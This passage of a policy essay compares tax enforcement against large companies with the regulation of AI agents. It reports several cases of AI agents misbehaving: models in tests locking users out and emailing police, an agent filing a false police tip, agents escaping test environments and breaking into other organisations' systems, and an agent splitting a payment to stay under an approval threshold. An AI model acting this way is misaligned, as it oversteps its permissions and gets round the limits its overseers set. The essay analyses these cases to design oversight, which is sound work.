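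The formula probably exaggerates how quickly secrets come out. Many people at UBS must have known about its American business, yet it continued for years. Colleagues' decisions about whether to report are not independent, because they have the same managers, sign the same confidentiality agreements and see what happened to the last person who complained. A company can also divide up the work so that few people see enough of it to recognise a fraud.

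### Laws for whistleblowers at AI companies

Lawmakers have begun to protect people who report dangers at AI developers:

| Law | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Bans retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. |
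| EU rules | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Since November 2025 the AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel. Protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Would ban retaliation for reporting AI security flaws, violations of law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. |

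SB 53 is the narrowest of these. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. The European channel accepts reports from anyone, but it is doubtful how far European law could protect an employee in San Francisco from an American employer.

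None of the three pays awards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about companies that mislead investors, which might cover some false statements about safety, but it has no programme specifically for dangerous AI.

Awards would matter because AI staff can lose a lot of money by speaking out. Many hold shares in their employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after press reports. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so an award at the IRS's top rate of 30% would be at most $300,000, which would not offset such losses.

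Awards to tax whistleblowers come out of the money they help recover. When an engineer prevents an AI disaster, there is no recovered money to fund an award. Legislators could instead pay fixed awards from a fund, perhaps financed by a fee on large developers. They would then need another way to screen out exaggerated claims, which the IRS does partly by paying only after it collects from the taxpayer. For example, the regulator could pay once it had confirmed the danger and ordered the developer to fix it. The regulator would need staff who could recognise the danger when an insider explained it, which is much easier than finding it themselves.

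### Fewer people who know

Fewer people may know enough to blow the whistle as AI models do more of the work. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Its engineers still direct and review that work, but reviewing a change takes less knowledge than writing it, and a person who directs dozens of agents can't know each task as well as someone who did it by hand.

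In the simple model, cutting the number of people who understand a project from 100 to 10 raises the chance that a secret about it is kept from 37% to 90%. The real change could be larger, because the last ten are likely to be senior staff with the most shares and the most responsibility for whatever went wrong. If an agent finds a way around a rule and no human at the company has noticed, there are no potential whistleblowers there.

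### AI agents as informants

The agents themselves would still have seen the work and might be able to report it. Some models already report wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes simulations in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had access to a command line and had been told to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police.

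*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this more systematically. The researchers gave agents from several developers ordinary work in simulated companies and planted evidence of misconduct in the files. Some model families contacted outsiders much more often than others. Agents reported less when their task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. They reported much more when their instructions included a sentence encouraging them to act morally.

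These results are discouraging for a regulator because deployed agents usually have complicated tasks and detailed workflows, and the company writes their instructions. A company with something to hide can also choose a model that rarely reports wrongdoing.

Models also report harmless acts. When Anthropic tested its auditing tool Petri in 2025, some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Current models may make fewer of these mistakes, but even a low error rate produces many false reports when agents carry out millions of tasks. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks, of which 1,000 involve real wrongdoing. If they reported 90% of the real cases and 0.1% of the innocent ones, a regulator would receive 900 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. That is nearly twice as many reports as the IRS Whistleblower Office received in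 2024, when it had 84 employees.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported. The site marked the tip as spam, and no harm seems to have followed. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The IRS discourages invented claims by making whistleblowers sign under penalty of perjury. That threat doesn't deter an AI agent, which has no money or freedom to lose, and it couldn't have deterred a person in this case because no person had decided to send the tip.

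In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a document describing how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude for now to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no system for handling such reports. These are good reasons, but the policy also shows that a developer can try to silence all of its agents at once, which no employer can do to its staff.

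The formula for keeping secrets also fails for copies of a model, because they have all had the same training and so don't act independently. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent have seen evidence of a fraud and that each reports it with an average probability of 1%. If they acted independently, the fraud would stay secret with a probability of about 0.004%. But there might be a 90% chance that their training produced a model that never reports such a fraud, and a 10% chance that it produced one that reports it one time in ten. The average probability of reporting is still 1%, but the fraud would stay secret with a probability of at least 90%, however many copies the company runs.

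If 20 employees separately describe the same fraud, an investigator has strong evidence, but agreement among 20 copies of one AI model that read the same ambiguous file adds little, because they may all misread it in the same way. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, though these are often trained on much of the same text.

Agents could probably contribute more safely by alerting people than by accusing anyone in public. A law could require each deployer to name a person to whom its agents can report concerns, and to store the reports and supporting records where neither agents nor managers can delete them. A regulator could inspect these files after an incident or a tip from a person. The named person would also be another insider who knows about the concerns and could blow the whistle, if the law protects them from retaliation.

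## Disputes and penalties after a scheme is found

After a tip, a disclosure or an audit exposes a scheme, the agency still has to work out how much tax is due and persuade the company or a judge. A large company can contest every step for years and may end up paying far less than the auditors first claimed.

Some of the largest disputes concern transfer pricing, the prices that companies within one group charge each other. These prices determine which country taxes the profit. If an American company sells its patents cheaply to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, the profits from those patents go there too. US law requires companies to use an arm's-length price, the price that unrelated parties would have agreed on.

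### Microsoft's factory in Puerto Rico

In 2003 Microsoft had about 85 employees in Humacao, Puerto Rico, burning Windows and Office onto CDs. The factory was there because of a tax break that would expire after 2005. In *When the IRS got tough on Microsoft, the tech giant got tougher*, Kiel (2020) uses court documents, public records and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Making a CD there cost up to nearly three times as much as outsourcing it, so a company memo treated closing the plant as the obvious choice. The one alternative it mentioned would need "very aggressive tax structuring". In 2004 the accounting firm KPMG persuaded Microsoft to try it.

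The next year a new Puerto Rican subsidiary bought the rights to Microsoft's technology for North and South America, which entitled it to a share of the profits there. The IRS calculated that over ten years the subsidiary would pay its parent about $31 billion and receive almost $70 billion. The $39 billion difference would avoid the 35% US tax rate. Puerto Rico agreed to tax it at between 0% and 2% in return for 46 new jobs.

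The IRS knew about Microsoft's deal, so the dispute was mostly over the price. IRS investigators found that Microsoft had assumed revenue growth of 4% for tax purposes while telling investors to expect 10% to 12%. They also found an error that understated revenue by about $15 billion. Shortly after the deal, a consulting firm valued the new subsidiary at $30.4 billion, although by the IRS's account it had been worth little or nothing the day before. One executive had written in a self-evaluation that the factory was "a pure tax play". Microsoft says it has always followed the law and paid what it owes.

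### Two audits and a change in the law

The IRS audited the deal for four years and sent Microsoft its findings in May 2011. The amount is not public, but *How a slick accounting maneuver led to a $29 billion tax bill* (Kiel, 2023) describes it as much smaller than the later claim. A week after the agency finished, Samuel Maruca took over a new IRS unit for such cases, with about 60 staff. He had spent decades advising companies on transfer pricing. He and Eli Hoory, a lawyer who had worked under him, thought the auditors had accepted too many of Microsoft's numbers. The IRS had also hired only one outside expert, while Microsoft would bring many to a trial. In early 2012 the agency withdrew its findings and began again.

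The new team was willing to use three powers that the IRS had mostly avoided:

- It warned Microsoft that it might "designate" the case for litigation, which means sending it straight to court without an appeal inside the agency.
- It hired the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel under a $2.2 million contract. The IRS had never before used an outside law firm to help with an audit.
- In October 2014, with the deadline for finishing the audit two months away, it issued a designated summons. This is a demand for evidence that can stop the clock while a court decides whether the company must comply. Before 2011, the IRS had last used one in 1996.

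Microsoft had sent the IRS more than a million pages by then. Hoory said much of this was irrelevant and other documents were still missing.

Microsoft challenged the summons, arguing that only IRS employees may question witnesses. The judge said the use of outside lawyers troubled him but ruled for the IRS. In 2015 Microsoft also joined the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups in a coalition that lobbied Congress against all three powers. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 included a milder version of what the coalition wanted. The IRS now has to follow a new procedure before it blocks an appeal or issues a designated summons, and outside lawyers may not question witnesses under oath.

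The IRS had hardly used these powers. It blocked appeals in 13 cases between 2010 and April 2019, according to Kiel. Between 2010 and 2018 it completed about 18,000 audits of companies with more than $1 billion in assets. The coalition may have been more worried about future cases. If so, the law had some effect even before it passed. In 2016 the IRS considered issuing a designated summons to Facebook but decided not to, even though its auditors had not finished gathering facts when time ran out.

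### The $28.9 billion claim

In January 2020 the judge ordered the release of almost all the remaining documents in the Microsoft case. He concluded that avoiding or evading tax was "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions. In September 2023 the IRS told Microsoft that it owed another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. This was several times more than the IRS had sought in any other publicly known audit. Microsoft replied that tax it had since paid on its overseas profits would reduce the total by about $10 billion.

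The case then went to the IRS's appeals office, which Maruca's team had considered bypassing. The case was still there on June 30, 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report, and the company plans to go to court if the appeal fails. The IRS is still auditing the company's returns for 2014 to 2017. No judge has ruled on the price, 21 years after the transfer. Microsoft earned $165.9 billion before tax in its latest financial year, so the claim, without penalties and interest, equals about two months of profit.

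### Coca-Cola and Meta

The IRS did send two comparable cases straight to court, with very different results.

| Case | What the IRS wanted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004–2013 | $28.9 billion in tax | In the IRS's appeals office |
| Coca-Cola, 2007–2009 | $3.3 billion in tax | $2.7 billion, which Coca-Cola has appealed |
| Facebook, 2010 transfer | A price of $19.9 billion instead of $6.3 billion | A price of about $8 billion |

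Coca-Cola has foreign subsidiaries that make the concentrate for its drinks. In 1996 it settled a dispute with the IRS by agreeing on a formula for dividing the profits. The formula left the subsidiaries more than half of the international profits from making concentrate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*. Coca-Cola kept using it after the years the settlement covered, and for a decade the IRS didn't object. The agency then compared the subsidiaries with independent bottlers, which earn much less, and moved about $9 billion of income back to the United States.

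The Tax Court largely agreed with the IRS in 2020 and set Coca-Cola's bill at $2.7 billion in 2024, or about $6.0 billion with interest, according to the company's *U.S. Tax Court Enters Decision in Ongoing Dispute*. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026) reports that the company paid and could owe $14 billion more if it loses. A federal appeals court heard the case in June 2026. Coca-Cola argued that the IRS should have warned it before dropping a method it had long accepted. The government replied that each tax year is treated separately and that the 1996 agreement protected the company only from penalties, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*.

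Facebook, now Meta, transferred rights to its platform outside the United States and Canada to an Irish subsidiary in 2010. Facebook valued the rights at $6.3 billion, while the IRS valued them at $19.945 billion. In May 2025 the Tax Court accepted the IRS's method, which forecasts the income from the rights and converts it into a present value. But it rejected important inputs, as Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook* explains. The IRS had counted revenue from sources that nobody had yet identified, and its discount rate was too low. The discount rate greatly affects the result, since an income of $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion at a rate of 10% but only $6.7 billion at 15%.

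*Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain, 2025) reports that the court found Facebook's transfer underpriced by $1.486 billion. That is about 11% of the increase the IRS had wanted. The two sides then disagreed about how to apply the ruling. Facebook calculated a price of $7.79 billion and the IRS $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025).

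In September 2025 the IRS sent Meta a new bill of almost $16 billion in tax and penalties for 2017 to 2019, based on the same transfer. It relied on a rule that lets it revise a price when actual profits differ greatly from the forecast. Meta went back to the Tax Court in December, arguing that the May ruling had already settled these questions, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). The IRS replied in August 2026 that the cases are not identical, according to Moses's *Meta's Litigation Distinct From Facebook's, IRS Says* (2026).

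The IRS understood how all three companies had moved their profits, but it could not easily establish the value of assets that nobody had sold to an outsider. Better auditors can expose a careless forecast, as they did at Microsoft, but even the best specialists would disagree about what Facebook's technology was worth in 2010. More staff would therefore not close the whole gap, because part of it comes from the difficulty of the analysis.

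### Settling by the odds

Most disputes end without a ruling. The IRS Office of Appeals, which is independent of the auditors, reviews contested cases and tries to settle them. It is the only part of the agency that may consider the risk of losing in court, according to TIGTA (2017), the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. An appeals officer who thinks the agency has a 30% chance of winning a $100 million claim might settle for $30 million. The government would get the same amount on average by going to court, but settling avoids the cost of a trial.

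Appeals often reduce the tax and penalties that the IRS seeks from companies. *Barriers Exist to Properly Evaluating Transfer Pricing Issues* (2016), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that appeals cut the tax that auditors claimed in transfer pricing cases by an average of 81%, as Kiel reports. The study analysed 213 audits closed between 2012 and 2014, according to Deloitte (2016). TIGTA's *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019) found that large companies that appealed got their penalties reduced or removed 94% of the time. Few large companies face a penalty in the first place. Where audits found at least $10,000 in extra tax, the IRS penalised 6% of the returns handled by its large-business division but 25% of those handled by its small-business division, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Is an Increase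 in LB&I Assertion of Penalties on the Horizon?* (2019).

An average cut of 81% could mean that appeals officers give too much away or that auditors ask for too much. Facebook's case suggests that auditors ask for too much, because a judge with no duty to compromise gave the IRS even less than an average settlement would have. Coca-Cola's case suggests that appeals officers give too much away, because the Tax Court upheld about 82% of the claim. That was worth $2.7 billion before interest, compared with about $630 million from an average settlement. Companies are also more likely to appeal when the auditors' case is weak.

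Even a fair settlement policy, based on each side's chance of winning in court, favors the side with more resources. Suppose the IRS has an even chance of winning $1 billion, and the company spends $10 million on experts who reduce that chance to 30%. The expected settlement falls from $500 million to $300 million, although the facts are the same. The settlement is also confidential, so other companies cannot learn from it where the limits are.

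An AI regulator that settled cases according to its chance of winning in court would have a more serious problem than a tax authority that did the same. If its staff couldn't explain an agent's plan to a judge, they would have little chance of winning, and the developer would pay little regardless of the harm. Developers would therefore pay less when their agents were harder to understand.

### Fewer staff for the largest disputes

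The IRS shrank from 99,628 employees at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 80,967 a year later. Its audit and collection staff fell from 38,991 to 29,722, according to Morgan Lewis. The agency partly protected its largest cases. It closed 281 audits of companies with at least $20 billion in assets in fiscal 2025, up from 250 the year before, though the extra tax its auditors recommended fell from $11.8 billion to $8.6 billion.

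In 55 of these audits, the companies disputed a total of about $7.4 billion, or 86% of the extra tax recommended for the whole group. Those cases now need appeals officers, lawyers and expert witnesses. The backlog of unfinished corporate audits has also grown since 2020. Harshberger (2026), in *Mountain of Big Legal Cases Faces IRS*, reports that tax practitioners expect the agency to take on fewer new cases and concentrate on bigger ones.

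A smaller IRS can still win individual cases, but companies know that an agency with a backlog of cases has a reason to settle. The staff shortage therefore reduces both the number of audits and the amount companies pay to settle.

### How large a penalty has to be

A standard rule in the economics of law is that if a violation causes harm H and the authorities catch it with probability p, the offender should pay about

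H / p

when caught. The offender's expected payment is then p × H/p = H, which is the harm. The payment includes any compensation or unpaid tax. In the model of tax evasion described earlier, H is the tax evaded.

Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking a rule, the violation does $10 million of harm to others, and the regulator catches one violation in ten. Dividing the harm by the chance of being caught gives a penalty of $100 million. If appeals then cut the penalty by 81%, the company pays $19 million when caught, so its expected penalty falls from $10 million to $1.9 million. It then gains $8.1 million on average by breaking the rule.

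| What the company pays if caught | Amount | Expected cost at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| H/p | $100 million | $10 million |
| H/p, cut by 81% | $19 million | $1.9 million |
| The harm plus a 20% penalty | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| The harm alone, cut by 81% | $1.9 million | $190,000 |

The last two rows are closer to American practice for large companies. The 81% cut comes from claims for tax, so applying it to a penalty is only an illustration. To restore full deterrence after such a cut, a legislature would have to raise the starting payment to $526 million, or the regulator would have to catch 53% of violations.

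A penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection is hard to impose when that probability is very small. A company can't pay more than it owns, and judges resist penalties that look out of proportion to the case in front of them. If the probability is one in ten, a company penalized by mistake also pays ten times the harm it supposedly caused. Raising the probability of detection is therefore usually better than raising the penalty without limit.

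### Who should bear the penalty for an AI agent

Since an AI agent cannot pay a fine, lawmakers must decide whether to fine the developer or the deployer. If an agent splits a payment to get around the approval rule, the deployer could have prevented it by limiting the agent's access to the bank account. But only the developer can retrain the model for all its customers, and a fine on one deployer gives the developer little reason to retrain it unless the deployer can pass the cost on to the developer.

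Two other sanctions do affect the agent itself. A regulator could order the developer to retrain it, which changes its behaviour whether or not the agent would respond to the order itself. The result is hard to check, because training can also teach a model to hide what it does, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests. Withdrawing the agent is easier to verify, and it costs the developer revenue. But it also punishes every customer who used the agent lawfully, so a regulator might begin by withdrawing a single ability, such as making payments.

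#### Punitive damages

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for relying on the developer's liability. Ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes, since a catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, and after the very worst, there might be no courts left to hear a claim. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases where an AI system's behaviour shows that it could have done something far worse. American courts normally award such damages only for malice or recklessness, and he would drop that requirement.

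Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If the same flaw is also likely to cause about five smaller cases that victims win in court, the court in each case should add $20 million in punitive damages to the compensation. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw before a catastrophe, and a regulator would not have to tell it how.

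The proposal depends on estimating a probability such as 1 in 10,000. In the Facebook case, qualified experts valued the same rights at $6.3 billion and $19.9 billion. Experts would probably disagree by much more about the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and the developer's experts would have better access to the model. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A ratio of nine is just enough for the H/p rule when p is 0.1, since the offender pays H in compensation and 9H in punitive damages, but it is far too low for a rare catastrophe. Large awards could also discourage developers from reporting near misses.

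Even so, Weil's approach makes the party that knows most about the model pay, and roughly estimated punitive damages might deter better than none. It would work best if developers were also required to carry insurance, which Weil supports, because a developer with few assets could otherwise ignore the threat of damages.

#### Duties on the agent

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that the law should also impose duties directly on AI agents. Developers would have to design agents to refuse to break the law, even when users tell them to. The agents would not need rights or property. The proposal is meant to close a gap in existing law, which often makes an employer responsible only when an employee has broken a legal duty. If an agent has no duties, a company might escape responsibility for conduct that would be illegal if a person did it.

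The main advantage of a law-following agent is that it refuses to commit the violation in the first place, so nobody has to detect it, prove it and argue about it for 20 years. This matters most when the agent works for someone who expects to escape punishment, perhaps because they control the police.

A duty to obey the law would stop an agent from leaving income off a tax return, but it would do less to prevent avoidance. An agent that followed only the wording of the law could have designed the Averill company for Evelyn Gregory, and one that also had to follow the law's purpose would face questions on which judges still disagree. Regulators would also need to test whether an agent obeys, and the agent may recognise the test. A duty on agents is therefore a useful addition to developer liability but a poor replacement for it, since somebody has to pay when the design fails.

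#### Taxing the agent

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan who co-wrote the commentary on Facebook's case, has proposed taxing autonomous AI. A tax could be useful for agents that earn money and have no identifiable owner, because it would give the government a reason to register them and track their income. Part of the revenue could go to victims whom nobody else compensates.

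But a tax on income is not a penalty. A harmful agent and a harmless one with the same profit would pay the same amount unless the rate depended on risk, which a regulator would then have to measure. The tax would also be difficult to collect, because an agent could move its income to a copy of itself in another country, much as Microsoft did with its subsidiary but at lower cost. The copies would have to set a price for whatever they sold to each other, and independent sellers might not offer anything comparable.

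### Acting before the dispute ends

Governments can tolerate slow tax disputes because interest compensates them for the delay. Interest had more than doubled Coca-Cola's $2.7 billion tax bill by the time the company paid it. Harm by an AI agent may be permanent, so a regulator has to be able to stop the agent's conduct before proving its case.

Tax law has a version of this power. When the IRS believes that a taxpayer is about to hide money or leave the country, it can demand payment at once, and the taxpayer can challenge the demand afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly suspend an agent or one of its abilities on reasonable suspicion. The developer would then lose money during the dispute, so it would want to explain the agent's behaviour quickly. Microsoft has had the opposite incentive, since it keeps the disputed money while its dispute continues.

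Regulators will sometimes suspend harmless agents, and will do so more often if they understand the agents poorly. A hearing before a judge within days of the suspension would limit the damage, as would compensating developers when the suspension had no reasonable basis.

### The European Commission's test

The European Commission, the EU's executive, may soon have to use powers of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.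 By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

The Commission's first obstacle may be the wording of the law. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release, but this exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Act's definition of that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape, so the companies have an argument. The Commission could reply that the exemption exists because work inside a laboratory affects nobody outside it, which was no longer true once the agents reached other people's computers. The exemption also wouldn't cover models already on sale.

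The second obstacle is staffing. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees. They also work on research funding and industrial policy, so only some of them are available for investigations. Maruca's unit had about 60 people for all its transfer pricing cases, and its second review of Microsoft still took years. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch than the IRS, but two simultaneous investigations of leading developers could occupy much of its technical staff.

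The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is more help than the IRS is now allowed to get from outside lawyers. Developers could object to particular experts, as Microsoft did when it complained that Quinn Emanuel also represented its competitors. Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them, so such conflicts of interest will be common.

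The maximum fine is modest by the H/p rule. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion. If the Commission caught one violation in ten, that fine would fully deter only harms of up to $150 million. Restricting access to the European market would be a stronger threat, but it would affect every European business that uses the model. The developer could expect those customers to lobby on its behalf.

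The Commission can also close a case by making a developer's commitments binding, much as the IRS settles a tax dispute. The value of such a deal would depend on whether officials could check that the company was keeping to it. They could much more easily check a promise to run tests on machines with no internet connection than a promise to train a model that would not try to escape.

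## Rules that work without understanding the scheme

Officials can check whether a computer has an internet connection without understanding the model that runs on it. Some tax rules need just as little analysis. A minimum tax sets the least a company must pay, however the company lowered its bill. Documentation rules and licences make the company prove its case, so an official who can't follow an arrangement may refuse it.

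### A floor under the tax bill

Since 2024, dozens of countries have applied a 15% minimum tax to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led the negotiations. For each country where it operates, a group divides the tax it paid by the profit it made there, and owes a top-up tax if the result is below 15%.

Suppose a company makes $1 billion in one country and pays 3% of it, or $30 million, in tax. Under a 15% minimum, it owes a top-up of the missing 12%, or $120 million, whether it got down to 3% through a low official rate, a private deal with the government or a scheme no tax official has ever seen. The real rules also exempt some profit, based on the company's payroll, buildings and equipment. If $50 million is exempt, the top-up falls to $114 million.

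The country where the company made the profit has the first claim to the top-up. If it doesn't collect, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that stays out therefore gives up revenue without saving the company anything. Ireland, whose standard company rate is 12.5%, decided to collect the top-up itself. It expects €5 billion from the 15% rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

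Microsoft's Puerto Rican deal put $39 billion of profit in dispute, which Puerto Rico taxed at 2% or less. Such a floor, set at 15%, would have raised between $5.1 billion and $5.9 billion without anyone having to decide what Microsoft's technology was worth. The IRS would still have had a reason to argue about the price, because the full US rate of 35% would have raised $13.7 billion, but it would have lost less if it failed.

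### What the minimum tax has achieved

The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate income tax, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, by Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza, compares groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold, before and after the tax began. Groups above the threshold paid higher effective rates, and there was little sign that they had cut investment or jobs. This method isolates the effect of the tax well, but the results may not apply to the very largest companies, which are far above the threshold and have the most to gain from tax planning.

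Michel (2026) argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that the global minimum tax raises modest revenue, less than the OECD promised, at a high cost.

The tax also weakens the incentive to move profits. A company that shifts a dollar of profit from a country with a 25% rate to one with a 3% rate would save 22 cents without the top-up, but saves 10 cents with it. OECD (2026) estimates that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% and raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. These figures come from a model that compares the current rules with a world without them, and the OECD warns that the effects may take time to appear.

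In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to weaken the rules by exempting groups with an American parent from the second and third claims, those of the parent's country and of other countries. The stated reason was that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). The exemption covers financial years from January 1, 2026, and only the United States qualified when the agreement came out, according to RSM. Skadden (2026) reports that the OECD will finish a review by 2029 that could change the terms.

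An American company in the example above would still owe the $120 million if the country where it made the profit collects its own top-up. If that country doesn't, no other country can collect it under the global rules, leaving only the US government's own taxes on foreign profits. City AM's *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption* points out that a haven can't offer a lower rate to American groups alone, but that one with mostly American investors might abolish its top-up. So a minimum tax, though easy to calculate, still depends on governments being willing to collect it.

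### Moving the base

A company that can't escape the rate has a reason to change the figures it applies to. The United States tried this kind of rule in 1986, after press reports that companies such as General Electric had reported large profits to shareholders while paying no federal income tax. Congress used "book income", the profit a company reports to investors. From 1987 to 1989, a company subject to the minimum tax had to add half of the amount by which its book income exceeded its taxable income, and pay 20% on the total. Another $100 million of book income could therefore add $10 million to its tax bill.

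Several accounting studies found that the companies most exposed to the rule reported less profit in 1987 than expected, partly by moving it into 1986. According to a re-examination published in 2001, the way these studies picked out exposed companies could have created some of this pattern. From 1990, Congress replaced book income with a measure based on tax rules.

Congress returned to book income in 2022. Companies with average book profits above $1 billion a year now owe tax of at least 15% of those profits. Book income is an attractive base because managers want investors to see high profits, which gives them a reason not to understate them. However, Congress let companies subtract the faster write-offs for equipment that ordinary tax law allows. If a company reports $2 billion in profit and has $1 billion of extra write-offs, its minimum tax is $150 million, or 7.5% of its reported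 profit.

Governments can manipulate the tax base too. Suppose a country charges a company $150 million on $1 billion of profit and then returns $100 million. If the global rules treat the returned money as a tax cut, the company has paid 5% and owes a top-up of $100 million. But the rules treat some credits that governments pay in cash as income. If the $100 million is such a credit, the company has paid $150 million on $1.1 billion, or 13.6%, and owes only $15 million. A country that used to compete with low tax rates can compete with these credits instead.

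A minimum tax still needs auditors, but they can concentrate on a few figures for each country instead of every way a company might have reached them.

### Making the taxpayer prove it

In most American tax disputes, the taxpayer has to prove that the agency is wrong, unlike in a criminal trial, where the government has to prove its case. The taxpayer also has to keep records that support each deduction.

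The Broadway star George M. Cohan spent freely on travel and entertainment in the early 1920s and kept no accounts. In 1930 a federal appeals court held that he must have spent something, and told the tax authorities to estimate his expenses instead of allowing no deduction. Congress ended that leniency for travel, entertainment and gifts in 1962. A business traveller now loses the deduction if there are no records of the trip's cost, time, place and purpose, even if nobody doubts the trip took place.

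Transfer pricing has a similar rule. When the IRS makes a large correction to a company's internal prices, the company can avoid a penalty if it documented a reasonable pricing method by the time it filed its return and hands over the documents within 30 days of a request. Many countries also require the largest multinational groups to report their profit, tax and number of employees in each country.

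Anyone can see from the table that a subsidiary with ten employees made $1 billion. But the file may contain hundreds of pages arguing that an independent company would have made the same, and checking that argument takes the same skill as an audit.

Moving the burden of proof gets the file written, but it doesn't help officials understand it. An official who can't follow the file has to accept it or refuse it. If officials usually accept, companies will learn to write long files. Requiring officials to refuse whatever they can't follow solves that problem, but it hurts people whose affairs are honest though complicated.

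### The cost of wrongful refusals

Let q be the chance that an activity is harmful, H the harm if officials allow it and it turns out badly, and B the benefit lost if they refuse and it was harmless. Refusing is better on average when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which means when

q > B / (B + H)

If approving a harmful activity would be as bad as refusing a beneficial one, officials should refuse only when the activity is more likely than not to be harmful. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, they should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%.

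Tax agencies have sometimes refused claims far too readily. In the 2010s the Dutch tax agency made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often for whole years, because of small faults such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The rule was easy to apply because officials didn't have to check whether the parents had used the childcare.

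American parents who claim a tax credit for low earners face a milder version of this problem. If the IRS asks for proof that a child lived with them, they need school or medical records, and many never manage to answer. In 2004 the IRS's internal ombudsman, the National Taxpayer Advocate, studied people who had asked the IRS to reconsider after they lost the credit in an audit. About 43% of them got more money. People with good cases are more likely to ask, so the error rate among everyone who lost the credit was probably lower, but the demand for proof clearly burdened many people who were entitled to it.

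Licensing imposes the same burden before anyone acts. A drug company can't sell a medicine until it has shown the regulator that the medicine is safe and works. The regulator's staff still have to read the evidence, but they can demand trials in a form they know how to judge. This delays good drugs, and the patients harmed by the delay are harder to identify than those injured by a bad drug. A regulator that fears blame will therefore tend to refuse too often.

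### Limits on an AI agent

A limit on results is attractive for AI agents because it doesn't depend on following their reasoning. The agent that split a $50,000 debt into six payments did so to stay below an approval threshold. If its company's bank refused to let all of the company's agents together spend more than $20,000 a day without approval, the agent could not get around that limit by splitting payments, or by any other plan, even one that no human could understand.

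Such a limit has to apply to a quantity that the agent can't misstate. In the 1820s, British excise law required distillers to run new spirit through a locked box with glass sides, and an excise officer held a key. The distiller could watch and test the spirit but couldn't divert any before it was measured. For an AI agent, the measurement has to come from a system that the agent can't alter, such as a bank's ledger or a cloud provider's billing records, and not from a spending report that the agent writes itself.

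The quantity also has to track the harm, which is harder to arrange:

| Limit | What enforces it | Harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on spending | The bank | False reports, leaks and other harm that costs nothing |
| Cap on computing | The cloud provider | Dangerous work that needs little computing |
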